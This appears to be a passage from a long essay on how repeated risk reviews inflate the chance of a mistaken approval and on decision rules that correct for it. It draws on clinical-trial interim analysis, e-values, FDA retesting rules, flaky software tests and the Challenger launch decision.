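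A company can also have a policy of treating each attempted fix as the start of a new case and setting aside all earlier results. The reviewer then goes back to 50% every time the engineers change something. If the fixes don't work, the company has a memoryless committee again, even if every review was a careful Bayesian analysis.

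## Decision rules that keep the chance of a mistaken go fixed

Starting afresh after every fix is dangerous because each new review has the same threshold for a go, however many reviews came before it. A company can correct for this without requiring Bayesian arithmetic from its reviewers. Before the first review, it can decide what chance of a mistaken go it will accept over the whole series and choose a rule that keeps to that figure. In the twelve-review example, a natural target is 15.9%, the risk from a single review.

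### A higher bar for every review

The simplest rule keeps the memoryless committee and raises its bar. The chance of a mistaken go over twelve reviews is 15.9% if each review ends in no-go with probability 0.841^(1/12), or 98.6%. A normal error is below 2.19 with that probability. Because the step is worth −1, the bar has to be 2.19 − 1 = 1.19.

A step worth +1 now passes a single review only 42.5% of the time, but it passes at least one of twelve reviews 99.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a single review with the bar at 0. Twelve reviews at the higher bar are therefore as safe as one review at the old bar, and they miss far fewer good steps. The main drawback is delay, since the good step needs 2.4 reviews on average instead of 1.2.

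The right bar depends on how many reviews there will be. If the company keeps the bar at 1.19 and continues for a second year, the chance of a mistaken go rises to 29.2%. For weekly reviews over one year, the bar has to be 1.71. That is a small increase for more than four times as many reviews, and good steps get through sooner, on average about 22 days after the first review instead of 41. A committee that adjusts its bar can therefore meet often, provided that a week is long enough for the errors to be independent.

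Bostrom and colleagues set the bar with a different aim. They look for the one that gives the best average outcome when true values and errors both follow the standard normal distribution, as in the earlier payoff table. With two agents the best bar is 0.54, and with four it is 1. If n reviews share a bar at T, the average payoff is

n/(2√π) × e^(−T²/4) × the mean of Φ(W)^(n−1)

where W is now normal with mean T/2 and variance 1/2. For two reviews at the best bar, this comes to 0.308. With the bar at 0, a second review added nothing to the 0.282 from the first, so the higher bar is what makes it worth holding. For twelve reviews the best bar is about 1.60, and the payoff is 0.348, compared with 0.128 when the bar is at 0. With the bar at 1.60, a step worth exactly 0 has about an even chance of approval within the year, so the bar in effect is back at 0, where the company's policy says it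 is.

This is how rational agents can escape most of the curse without talking to one another. Experienced auction bidders do something similar, called *bid shading*, when they bid what the item would be worth if theirs were the highest bid. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do the equivalent calculation when the value of a step is hard to quantify. A single developer has an easier task than the rational agents because it doesn't have to guess how many others face the same choice. But it does have to know how many reviews it will hold, and a company that intends to keep reviewing until the model is ready doesn't know that.

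When reviews share some of their error, a raised bar is safer than planned. With the bar at 1.19, the risk is about 10% if the reviews share half of the variance and 1.4% if they share all of it. A company that wrongly assumes its reviews are independent will therefore be too strict, which is less dangerous than being too lenient.

### More than one favourable review

A company can also leave the bar at 0 and require more than one favourable review. The table applies several such rules to the twelve-review example, assuming each review has a fresh error.

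| Rule | Mistaken go (V* = −1) | Step worth +1 passes | Average reviews for a step worth +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First go counts, bar at 0 | 87.4% | over 99.9% | 1.2 |
| First go counts, bar at 1.19 | 15.9% | 99.9% | 2.4 |
| Any two passes | 59.0% | over 99.9% | 2.4 |
| Two passes in a row | 22.0% | over 99.9% | 2.6 |
| Three passes in a row | 3.4% | 99.1% | 4.3 |
| Running average above 0, from the second review | about 10% | over 99.9% | 2.1 |
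| Majority of twelve reviews | 0.1% | 99.4% | 12 |
| Average of twelve reviews | 0.03% | over 99.9% | 12 |

If the committee requires two passes in a row, a harmful step has a 22.0% chance of being approved at some point in twelve reviews. It passes any particular pair of consecutive reviews only 2.5% of the time, but twelve reviews contain eleven overlapping pairs. If the committee instead accepts any two passes, ignoring the refusals between them, the risk is 59.0%.

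Holding all twelve reviews and deciding once on the pooled estimate almost eliminates the mistake. If true values again follow the standard normal distribution, the average payoff is 0.383, compared with 0.128 for going ahead at the first positive review and 0.399 for a company that knew every true value. However, every step has to wait for the twelfth review, even one that looked excellent in January. The company could avoid most of that delay by having several panels work separately in the same month. Three panels would give a payoff of 0.345, nearly as much as twelve reviews with the best bar.

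A majority vote does almost as well as the average and needs much less detail from past reviews. A committee whose minutes record only "go" or "no-go" can still apply it by taking the step if at least seven of the twelve reviews were favourable. Bostrom and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote comes close to the best possible payoff with five agents, and they point out that one extreme estimate cannot determine the result by itself.

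They also consider a deliberately arbitrary rule under which the tallest agent decides for everyone. A single company could do the equivalent by naming one review in advance, such as December's, as the only one that can approve the step. That brings the risk back to 15.9% without any calculation, but it wastes the other eleven reviews.

The running average deserves more attention than these because it is nearly as quick as the memoryless rule. Most of its mistakes happen at the first review, so forbidding a go at that review cuts the risk from 19.9% to about 10%. A good step still needs only 2.1 reviews, so this rule is safer and faster than a bar at 1.19.

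Its advantage, like that of every rule that combines reviews, depends on the errors being fresh. If half of the error variance is shared, even the average of all twelve reviews has a risk of 8.7%, hardly better than the 10% for the raised bar. If all of it is shared, a second pass only repeats the first, and the running average and two passes in a row both have a risk of 15.9%.

### Planned looks and an error budget

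Medical statisticians developed more refined versions of these rules to allow a trial to stop early when the evidence is overwhelming. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares the three best-known rules for a trial with five equally spaced looks. Pocock's rule requires a p-value below about 1.6% at every look. Peto's requires one below 0.1% at the first four looks and below 5% at the last. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires an extremely low p-value at first, but the threshold rises to about 4% by the last look. All three keep the overall false-positive rate at about 5%, compared with 14.2% for five uncorrected looks.

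The first two columns of thresholds in the table are z-scores for the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming rules. The last two columns show how much of the 5% two closely related rules have used by each look.

| Look | Pocock bar | O'Brien–Fleming bar | Budget spent, Pocock type | Budget spent, O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 1.5% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
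| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Gordon Lan and David DeMets developed the idea of an error budget into a flexible method. It grew out of experience with clinical trials, as DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, explain. The researchers choose a *spending function*, which fixes how much of the permitted error they may have used by the time they have collected a fraction t of the planned data. At each look they set the bar so that the chance of a false positive up to that point matches the function. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* traces the method to an earlier proposal by Eric Slud and L. J. Wei, who specified in advance how much error to spend at each look, and gives the two functions behind the table. For a total budget α they are

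Pocock type: α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 × (1 − Φ(z/√t))

where z is the bar for a single test, 1.96 when α is 5%.

Lan and DeMets's method doesn't require equally spaced looks, and *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* notes that it allows for unplanned ones. But the timing of the looks must not depend on the results. A committee that calls an extra review because the last result came close to the bar has broken this condition, even if it calculates the new bar carefully.

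The lymphoma trial that Pocock reconstructed shows why researchers have to choose the rule beforehand. At the fifth look, the difference between the treatments had a z-score of 2.06, well below Pocock's threshold of 2.41 but just above the O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 2.04. Researchers who chose between these two respectable rules after seeing the data could have concluded either that the difference was significant or that it wasn't.

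The rules also differ in how much data they need and when they stop. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* redesigns a completed trial of a myeloma treatment and finds that it would have needed 702 patients with O'Brien–Fleming spending and 838 with Pocock spending. Pocock spending uses more of the error budget early and leaves less for the final analysis, so the trial must allow for more patients. However, the Pocock version would have ended at the second look, because the treatment seemed unlikely to succeed by then, while the O'Brien–Fleming version would have continued.

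A trial can still stop early under rules that limit the overall chance of a false positive. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure that removes blood clots from stroke patients. The investigators planned to check the results at 25%, 50% and 75% of the data, and stopping at the first check required a one-sided p-value below 1.25%. After 174 of the planned 690 patients, the p-value was 0.4%, and they stopped enrolling. The estimated benefit was almost unchanged across all 221 patients enrolled by then.

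Some trials require stronger evidence to declare a benefit than to raise an alarm about harm. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, the plan for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, requires a z-score of 4.33 for benefit after a quarter of the data but only 2.37 for harm. A risk review has the same reason to require stronger evidence for a go than for an alarm, because the question stays open after a mistaken alarm but not after a mistaken go.

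A company shouldn't copy the bars in the table unchanged. If it applied them to the running average, with one new review at each look, a step worth 0 would pass within five reviews 2.5% of the time, since only half of the 5% falls on the favourable side, and a step worth −1 would almost never pass. But a step worth +1 would pass only about half the time under Pocock's rule and 60% of the time under the O'Brien–Fleming rule. Trials can use strict bars because they collect data from hundreds of patients, which provide much more information than five rough estimates.

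The budget itself is easier to borrow. A memoryless committee could allow half of its 15.9% risk for the first review of a step worth −1, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third, and so on. The bars would then be 0.41, 0.75, 1.06 and 1.33, and would keep rising. Because the fractions never add up to more than one, the total risk stays below 15.9% even if the company reviews the step forever, which no constant bar can achieve. A step worth +1 passes within twelve reviews 98.7% of the time and needs 1.6 reviews on average.

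This is the opposite of O'Brien–Fleming spending, which saves nearly all of the allowed chance of error for the end because a trial has little data at its early looks. A memoryless committee has as much evidence at its first review as at its twelfth, so it gains nothing by waiting. The drawback is that refusals gradually become final. By the twelfth review the threshold is 2.95, and a step worth +1 passes less than 3% of the time.

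### Rules that allow a stop at any time

Error budgets still require someone to keep a record of each look at the evidence. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, published in 1945, removes that requirement because it uses only the evidence. It multiplies the likelihood ratios from successive observations, as a Bayesian reviewer does, and stops when the product reaches an upper or lower limit.

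With limits of 19 and 1/19, the company in the twelve-review example goes ahead when its estimates add up to at least +1.47 and refuses for good when they add up to −1.47 or less, because each estimate x multiplies the ratio by e^(2x). A step worth +1 or −1 takes about 2.3 reviews to settle on average, and the decision is wrong about 1.7% of the time. A single decision on a pooled estimate would need between four and five reviews to be as accurate. Wald's test needs fewer on average because it stops early in clear cases and continues in doubtful ones.

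If the company drops the lower limit, a refusal never becomes final, but the chance of a mistaken go hardly changes. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that without this limit, Wald's test is a special case of a newer method based on *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true.

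*Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) explains e-values through betting. A ticket costs $1 and pays out the e-value in dollars, and the buyer can reinvest her winnings from each test in the next. If the hypothesis is true, Ville's inequality limits her chance of ever turning $1 into $20 to at most one in twenty, so reaching $20 is strong evidence against the hypothesis.

For a risk review, the hypothesis is that the step is harmful. Suppose the minutes record only go or no-go. A step worth −1 gets a go 15.9% of the time, and a step worth +1 gets one 84.1%. Before each review, a supporter of the step bets all her money on tickets that pay $5.30 per dollar after a go and 19 cents after a no-go. If the step is worth −1, the average payout is $1 per dollar bet, so the bet is fair.

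One go and one no-go cancel out and return her to $1. Two more gos than no-gos bring her to $28, so the rule "approve at $20" means approving once gos outnumber no-gos by two. A step worth −1 has a (0.159/0.841)², or 3.6%, chance of ever reaching that lead, while a step worth +1 reaches it after 2.9 reviews on average. Under this rule, the company in the opening example would not have approved, because its eleven no-gos outnumber its one go by ten.

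The guarantee covers steps worth −1 or less. A step worth −0.5 would get through 19.9% of the time. To cover every harmful step, the tickets must be fair even for a step worth 0, which gets a go in half of its reviews. The tickets can then pay only $1.68 after a go and 32 cents after a no-go, and a step worth +1 takes about twelve reviews to reach $20. Protecting against slightly harmful steps therefore takes many reviews, and a company may reasonably decide that it needs the strong guarantee only for serious harm.

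A test that allows stopping at any time requires stronger evidence than one planned for a fixed number of estimates. For normal errors and a 5% error rate, one such test that Grünwald and colleagues describe rejects the hypothesis that the true value is 0 only if twelve estimates average at least 0.88. An ordinary test, planned for exactly twelve estimates and used once, requires an average of at least 0.57.

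In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) apply e-values to audits in which the auditor chooses test cases as she goes. She looks for a group of inputs on which an AI system performs below an agreed standard, and may declare that she has found one as soon as her e-value is large enough. A pass is harder to justify, because a search that has found nothing so far might still succeed. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the auditor claims only that she will find a fault within a certain number of cases, no valid test can do better than chance at certifying a pass before she has used them all.

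In their simulations, an auditor who knew where the fault was needed as few as 15 to 25 cases to find it. Auditors who followed sampling plans fixed in advance often passed faulty systems. The statistics were correct, since those audits would have found nothing, but a pass from a weak auditor is little evidence that the system is sound. E-values also can't correct a faulty assumption that every test shares. The tickets are fair only if the supporter's odds correctly describe how often a harmful step gets a go, given everything that has happened before.

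### Refusals that stay closed

Under the last rule, the company commits itself not to reopen a refusal without new evidence, and to weigh any new evidence together with the old. In the twelve-review example no new evidence arrives, so the first decision stands and the risk of a mistaken go is 15.9%. The drawback is that 15.9% of steps worth +1 stay refused.

An imperfect commitment still helps. Suppose the company breaks its rule after a quarter of its refusals and holds another review from scratch. By the formula for a reviewer who accepts some refusals as final, a step worth −1 eventually gets through 20.1% of the time. If the company does so after half of its refusals, the figure is 27.4%.

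Philosophers also debate whether it is rational to keep a resolution once one's judgment has shifted. Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, uses the example of someone who decides to eat one biscuit with her coffee and then, at teatime, judges that it would be best to have a second. According to Richard Holton, a resolution is meant to stop her from reopening the question. But he and John Broome accept that once she has reopened it, the resolution no longer gives her a reason to abstain. She then acts on her present judgment and takes the second biscuit.

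A committee with a favourable estimate in front of it will find the case for going ahead persuasive, and its earlier commitment will look like a formality. The rule therefore has to apply before the committee sees the estimate. Somebody outside the committee could decide whether there is new evidence, without judging whether going ahead is a good idea.

Gold proposes that the person at teatime think of herself as one member of a team of all her past and future selves, and ask what the team should do. A committee that likewise asks what it should conclude from all its reviews together will arrive at something like the pooled estimate.

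Medical trials also have *futility* rules, which end a trial that is unlikely to show a benefit. Ciolino and colleagues note that adding one does not increase false positives. Their example is a trial of intensive blood-sugar control after a stroke. It was due to enrol 1,400 patients but ended after 1,151, when 20.5% of those on the intensive treatment had done well, compared with 21.6% of the others. The investigators had kept the right to overrule the futility rule. A company that keeps a similar right over its refusals should set its bar for a go as if it might use that right, because a refusal that is later overruled does not give the protection of a final one.

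### The cost of waiting and the value of another look

Most of these rules delay good steps, and delay can do serious harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superintelligent AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He supposes that people now have 40 years left to live on average and that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400. Launching at once then gives people more expected years of life than never launching, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. When waiting makes the launch safer, the best choice in his models is often a delay, typically of months or a few years.

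These results are based only on the interests of people alive today. Bostrom leaves for later work the view that future generations also count. On that view, extinction is far worse relative to a delay.

His paper also models repeated safety tests. A system whose chance of causing a catastrophe is r fails a test with probability r, and the company tests again each time safety work has reduced r by a fifth. The best policy in this model uses the whole test record and waits longer when tests keep failing. A company that launched as soon as it passed a test would do much worse. If r started at 80%, it would launch with an average risk of about 57%, even though the safety work reduced the risk and every test result was reported accurately.

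Whether a higher bar is worth the delay depends on how much value a good step loses each month. Raising the bar from 0 to 1.19 in the twelve-review example delays a step worth +1 by about 1.2 months and lowers the chance of taking a step worth −1 by 71.5 percentage points. If the two kinds of step are equally common, the higher bar is better unless a good step loses more than about 60% of its value per month of delay. This break-even point falls to about 7% a month if nine steps in ten are good, and to about 0.5% if ninety-nine in a hundred are. So a company that is confident in its projects and loses a lot by waiting has a case against this bar, but a weaker one against the running average, which delays a good step less.

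The possibility of another review is also a reason to be stricter now. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that someone deciding whether to develop a natural area irreversibly should require a larger expected benefit if better information is coming, even if she is indifferent to risk. This is because she can still choose either option later if she waits, but she can't undo development.

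The option of a second review raises the bar for going ahead after the first. Suppose a company can hold one more review and would then decide using both estimates, and that true values and errors follow the standard normal distribution. Without a second review, the company should go ahead whenever its first estimate is above 0. If it can review again, but the delay would reduce the step's value by 5%, it should go ahead at once only if the first estimate is above 0.95. The bar is 0.52 if the delay would reduce the value by 20%, and 0.23 if it would reduce it by half. The bar gets closer to 0 as the loss from delay grows, but it stays above 0 as long as another review might change the decision. A memoryless committee therefore makes a mistake when it treats the chance to review again as a reason to worry less about each review.

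### Whether people adjust unaided

To set any of these bars, people have to think about their own later decisions, and they seem to be bad at it. Chakraborty and Kendall (2022), in *Noisy Foresight*, tested this in online experiments with 500 people. In the simpler version, 249 participants each started with a dollar. They could withdraw part of it at a known rate, such as $1.50 for each dollar, and leave the rest in a risky project. The project then offered either a high return, such as $2.20, or a low one. If the return was low, they could take a fixed $1 instead.

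The size of the low return should therefore make no difference, because she will turn it down and take the dollar whether it is 30 cents or nothing. But about 60% of participants invested less when the low return was worse, as if they might end up accepting it. They almost never accepted it, apart from a minority whom the researchers excluded for repeatedly choosing the smaller payment. Participants also learned almost nothing over twenty rounds, even though they had repeatedly seen themselves make the right choice. A version with three stages and 251 other participants gave similar results.

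In the best-fitting model, people expect their future selves to make mistakes, especially when the options are close in value. This expectation was wrong in the experiment, and it led people to withdraw money too early, giving up a later choice they would have made well. A committee that undervalues its next review in the same way will go ahead too soon.

The comparison is loose, because the participants were individuals playing for a few dollars and their later choices were nearly always correct. A committee does make mistakes in later reviews, so it has good reason to expect them. Still, the experiment makes it hard to believe that a committee will work out the right adjustment just from having done many reviews.

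Kendall's advice, in the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions*, is to "plan future choices before you think about what to do today". For a risk review, that means writing down the number of reviews, the threshold for approval at each one and the grounds for reopening a refusal before anyone sees the first estimate. The timing matters because, after a refusal, people will know which change to the rules would turn it into a go.

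## Retesting until a pass in medicine, software and spaceflight

Drug manufacturers in the United States already have to write their retesting rules before they see a result. Before a company can sell a batch of tablets, its laboratory must check, among other things, how much active ingredient they contain. A typical specification allows 90% to 110% of the intended amount. Suppose a batch really contains 89%, and the laboratory's measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The batch passes a single test 15.9% of the time. If the laboratory tests up to twelve times, stopping at the first pass and discarding the failures, the batch passes 87.4% of the time. This is the same situation as the twelve-review example, with the sale of the batch as the step.

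Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors have caught firms retesting until they get a pass. The agency calls this "testing into compliance" in its industry guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022).

### A failed batch of tablets

Much of the guidance follows a court case, *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*. In 1992 the government asked a federal court to restrict Barr's products, partly because of how the manufacturer handled failed tests. Judge Alfred Wolin ruled in 1993 and disagreed with both sides about what a failed test means.

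The government argued that one result outside the specification fails a batch unless the company can show that the result was invalid. Wolin called this extreme, because one bad tablet in a million would then be enough to reject the batch. The arithmetic supports him. A batch that really contains 91% is within the limits, but a laboratory that tested it twelve times would get at least one failure 87.4% of the time. Letting one failure decide can therefore reject a good batch, which is the opposite of the error that comes from letting one pass decide.

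Barr had once thrown away some failing first results, but by the time of the hearing it had a written rule for chemical tests. If a laboratory investigation found no cause for the failure, two more analysts retested the same sample. Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the specification. This rule gives the bad batch, which contains 89%, a 16.7% chance of release, only slightly higher than the 15.9% chance with a single test.

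Wolin rejected the two-out-of-three rule anyway. Results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass, although one witness called it a gamble to assume from such close results that the true value was 91. Wolin also thought that the right amount of retesting depends on the history of the product and the batch, which a fixed rule ignores. If the average was too low, Barr took a new sample, which gave the batch another chance to pass. Wolin allowed new samples only in limited circumstances, such as when there was evidence that the first sample did not represent the batch.

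Wolin also held that retesting cannot continue "ad infinitum". A company's procedure must set in advance the point at which testing ends, and the company must then reject the batch if the results are unsatisfactory. He declined to say how many retests are enough. An FDA inspector had testified that three passes out of four, or five out of six, could not overcome an unexplained failure, but that seven out of eight possibly could.

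FDA soon added parts of the ruling to its guide for inspectors, according to Pink Sheet's *QUALITY CONTROL LAB DATA MUST BE RETAINED BY PHARMACEUTICAL FIRMS*. The present guidance describes the following procedure after a failed test:

1. The analyst keeps the tested material and tells a supervisor. The supervisor checks the raw data, calculations, instruments and method, without assuming a cause.
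2. If there is clear evidence of a laboratory error, a retest replaces the failed result. The original data and an explanation stay on file.
3. If there is no such evidence, the company's quality unit investigates how the batch was made, whether the problem has occurred before and whether it could affect other batches.
4. The laboratory may retest part of the original sample, often using a second analyst. A written procedure has already set the maximum number of retests, and nobody should change that number because of the results.
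5. The quality unit receives every result, passing and failing, and decides. If the results are unsatisfactory at this point, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

The guidance is not binding, but the regulations behind it require the investigation. A company may not discard a failure just because later tests passed, and this rule protects most against lucky passes. Unless the company identifies something that went wrong in the test itself, the failure still counts when the quality unit decides.

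The quality unit can sometimes still release the batch. FDA gives the example of a first result of 89.5%, just below the limit, followed by seven retests between 98.8% and 99.1%. The investigators find no laboratory error, but production was normal and every other test agrees with the retests, so the quality unit might conclude that the first result was wrong. This seems reasonable, because the first result is about ninety standard deviations below the average of the retests. That gap is too large for ordinary measurement error, so something probably went wrong in the first test that nobody noticed. If a batch really contained 89%, it would pass seven retests in a row about once in 400,000 attempts, given the measurement error assumed above.

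FDA does not let companies average a failed result with its retests, which seems to conflict with the advantages of a pooled estimate. If the first result is 89% and the retests give 90% and 91%, the average of 90% meets the specification, but FDA points out that the retests tend to confirm the failure. The agency wants the quality unit to see the individual results because an average hides how much they vary. This matters most when the variation is in the product. If some tablets contain too much of a drug and others too little, the average may be perfect even though patients get the wrong dose. FDA therefore forbids companies to dismiss an extreme result as an outlier when they are testing whether tablets are uniform.

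A retest of the same sample has a new measurement error but shares any error in how the sample was taken with the first test. The company has to keep a record of every result. The quality unit can stop the process, and an FDA inspector can later read the records. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, a later court order also required Barr to report every failed test of reintroduced products directly to the FDA for two years, unless it had clearly documented a laboratory error.

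Once a company has rejected a batch, the FDA does not limit further testing to find the cause. Such tests can improve the next batch without giving the rejected one another chance to be sold.

### Two successful trials, out of any number

The FDA is less strict about how often a company may test whether a drug works. For decades it generally expected two convincing clinical trials before approving a drug, which in practice often meant two trials that showed a statistically significant benefit. Van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis (2017) point out in *A simulation study of the strength of evidence* that the convention did not specify how many unsuccessful trials a company could run alongside the two successful ones.

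Suppose a drug does nothing and each trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. (This is the usual 5% test, counting only errors in the drug's favour.) If the trials are independent, the chance of at least two successes in n trials is

1 − 0.975^n − n × 0.025 × 0.975^(n−1)

The two subtracted terms are the chances of zero successes and of exactly one success. The table also gives the chance of at least one success.

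| Trials run | At least one success | At least two successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 39.7% | 8.8% |

Requiring two successful trials gives strong protection against approving a useless drug if the company runs only two. If the company runs twenty, a useless drug is more likely to succeed in at least two of them than it would be to succeed if the company ran only one trial.

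Van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis examined how strong the total evidence is when exactly two trials have succeeded. They simulated sets of two, three, four, five and twenty trials, with 20 to 1,000 patients per group, and kept only the sets with exactly two significant results in the drug's favour. They calculated a Bayes factor from all the trials in each set, including the unsuccessful ones. Although every set met the two-success standard, the strength of the evidence varied widely. For drugs with no effect, the combined evidence usually pointed to no effect when there were many trials. When the drug had a small real effect and each group had 20 patients, the combined evidence from twenty trials pointed the wrong way in 10.4% of simulations.

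They warn that the FDA considers the drug's safety and the quality of each trial as well as the number of successes. The simulations show how weak the standard would be if a regulator relied on it alone.

A drug can work even if some of its trials fail. *True and false positive rates for different criteria of evaluating statistical evidence* gives the antidepressant citalopram as a real case with five trials. *Comparing the evidential strength for psychotropic drugs* counts sixteen depression trials of another antidepressant, paroxetine. The FDA considered nine of them questionable or negative, but the combined evidence favoured the drug by more than 10,000 to 1. Small trials often miss a real benefit, so some of those nine results were false negatives. A regulator can distinguish this case from a useless drug with two lucky trials by pooling all the results, but not by counting only the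 successes.

Each new trial enrolls new patients, so its error is largely new, but any flaw in a design that the company reuses carries over. The FDA can know about failed trials, as it did for paroxetine, so the weakness of the convention lies more in how the agency uses its record of trials than in what that record leaves out. The company decides whether to run another trial, and cost limits it more than any rule does. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) cites estimates of $30 million to $150 million for one of the large trials on which an approval depends. Twenty such trials would cost $600 million to $3 billion, which few companies would spend on a drug they expected to fail.

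Prasad and Makary, who were then senior FDA officials, announced that the agency would by default require one such trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory studies of how the drug works. They argued that two trials protect against luck but not against a poor design, such as a comparison with a substandard treatment. This is true, but with only one trial required, the first column of percentages in the table applies, unless the confirmatory evidence can stop a drug that passed by luck. A company with twenty chances and a useless drug would get at least one success about 40% of the time.

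Both officials have since left. In June 2026, FDA issued a draft guidance that makes more room for approvals based on one trial. The draft does not explicitly adopt the one-trial default, according to *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (Mondaq, 2026). The law has allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017, new drugs were most often approved on the basis of one study.

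### Software tests that disagree with themselves

Programmers routinely rerun failed tests, often automatically. When a programmer changes a large program, a computer runs hundreds or thousands of small tests to check that everything still works. Some of these tests are *flaky*, meaning they can both pass and fail on the same code. A test might fail because a network was slow, or because two parts of the program finished in an unusual order.

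Large companies report that flaky tests are common. John Micco of Google wrote in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (2016) that almost 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree and that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result. About 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Jordan Raine of GitHub wrote in *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020) that flaky tests had at one time caused a failure for about one in eleven code changes.

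Refusing to rerun tests would be impractical. If a change triggers 100 tests and each has a 1.5% chance of failing by accident, at least one will fail 78% of the time, even if the change is correct. Google therefore let programmers mark a test as flaky, so that the system reported a failure only after three failures in a row. If accidental failures are independent, this rule cuts the chance of a false alarm in the example to about 0.03%.

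The same rule can hide a real but intermittent fault. The test reports the fault only if it appears in all three runs, so the chance of a report is the cube of the chance that the fault appears in one run.

| How often the fault makes the test fail | Reported after one run | Reported after up to three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 100% |
| 90% of runs | 90% | 72.9% |
| 50% of runs | 50% | 12.5% |
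| 10% of runs | 10% | 0.1% |

Although rerunning a failed test cannot hide a fault that appears on every run, it can easily hide one that appears only occasionally. Such a fault can still matter a great deal to users. If a program runs a million times a day and fails in one run out of ten, it fails 100,000 times a day, yet a test that is rerun after each failure has almost no chance of reporting the problem.

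Flaky tests involve a different kind of randomness from the errors in a risk review, which affect only the reviewer's estimate. A flaky failure may come from a fault in the test, but it may also correctly show that the program is unreliable, as one weak tablet can show that a batch is uneven. In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), Luo, Hariri and colleagues studied how programmers had repaired flaky tests in open-source projects. In 24% of the repairs, the programmers changed the program being tested, sometimes along with the test, and 94% of those changes fixed a real bug. Ignoring every failure that went away on a rerun would have left those bugs in place.

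Micco saw this danger, and also complained that the three-failure rule encouraged programmers to ignore flakiness in their own tests. GitHub tried to learn from reruns by repeating a failed test in the same process, then with the clock moved forward, and then on a different machine. A test that passed only on the different machine suggested a problem with the first machine or with what had run on it before. The system recorded flaky failures and assigned the most disruptive ones to programmers to fix. The share of changes affected by flaky failures fell to about one in two hundred.

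Rerunning a software test changes the timing and the conditions on the machine but not the code. The company has a record of the first failure only if its system saves that result instead of replacing it with the later pass. Programmers can usually stop a change at any time, and can often undo it after release. This makes a mistaken approval less harmful than in medicine, which partly explains why software companies tolerate so much retesting. That justification is weaker for software in a pacemaker or an aircraft.

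### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had recommended against launching, but the company reversed that recommendation the same night. The commission that investigated the accident, led by William Rogers, describes these events in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

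The engineers worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, which respond more slowly when cold. The forecast was for a night well below freezing. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. Hot gas had got past an O-ring on that launch. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, who were responsible for the boosters, challenged the recommendation. One said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Another pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature might not be the cause.

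Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against launching. Jerald Mason, a senior manager, then said the company had to make a management decision and told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch. Thiokol returned to the call and told NASA that the evidence about temperature was inconclusive and that the seals had enough safety margin.

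One can read this as a case of noisy judgment. The evidence was hard to interpret, and the company reached opposite conclusions about it in one evening. If its estimate was close to the threshold, a small shift in emphasis could have changed the answer. Discussion resumed within minutes of the no-go and ended with the go. On this reading, the managers made an honest mistake of a kind that repeated review makes more likely.

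The commission, however, concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly testified that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove that it was not.

Such a change can matter far more than a new random error. Suppose a launch is worth −1 and the errors are as in the twelve-review example. If the launch needs good evidence in its favour, which puts the bar at +1, a single review approves it 2.3% of the time. If only good evidence of danger can stop the launch, the bar drops to −1 and a single review approves it 50% of the time.

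Pressure explains the record better than fresh errors in judgment do. Such errors would probably have changed the minds of at least some of the engineers, but Boisjoly and Thompson held to their view. The people making the decision changed, and so did the standard of proof. The managers may still have been honestly uncertain, since pressure works best on people who see some merit in either answer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a further explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal over many flights. That shared error would have affected every review of the joint, whatever anyone intended that night.

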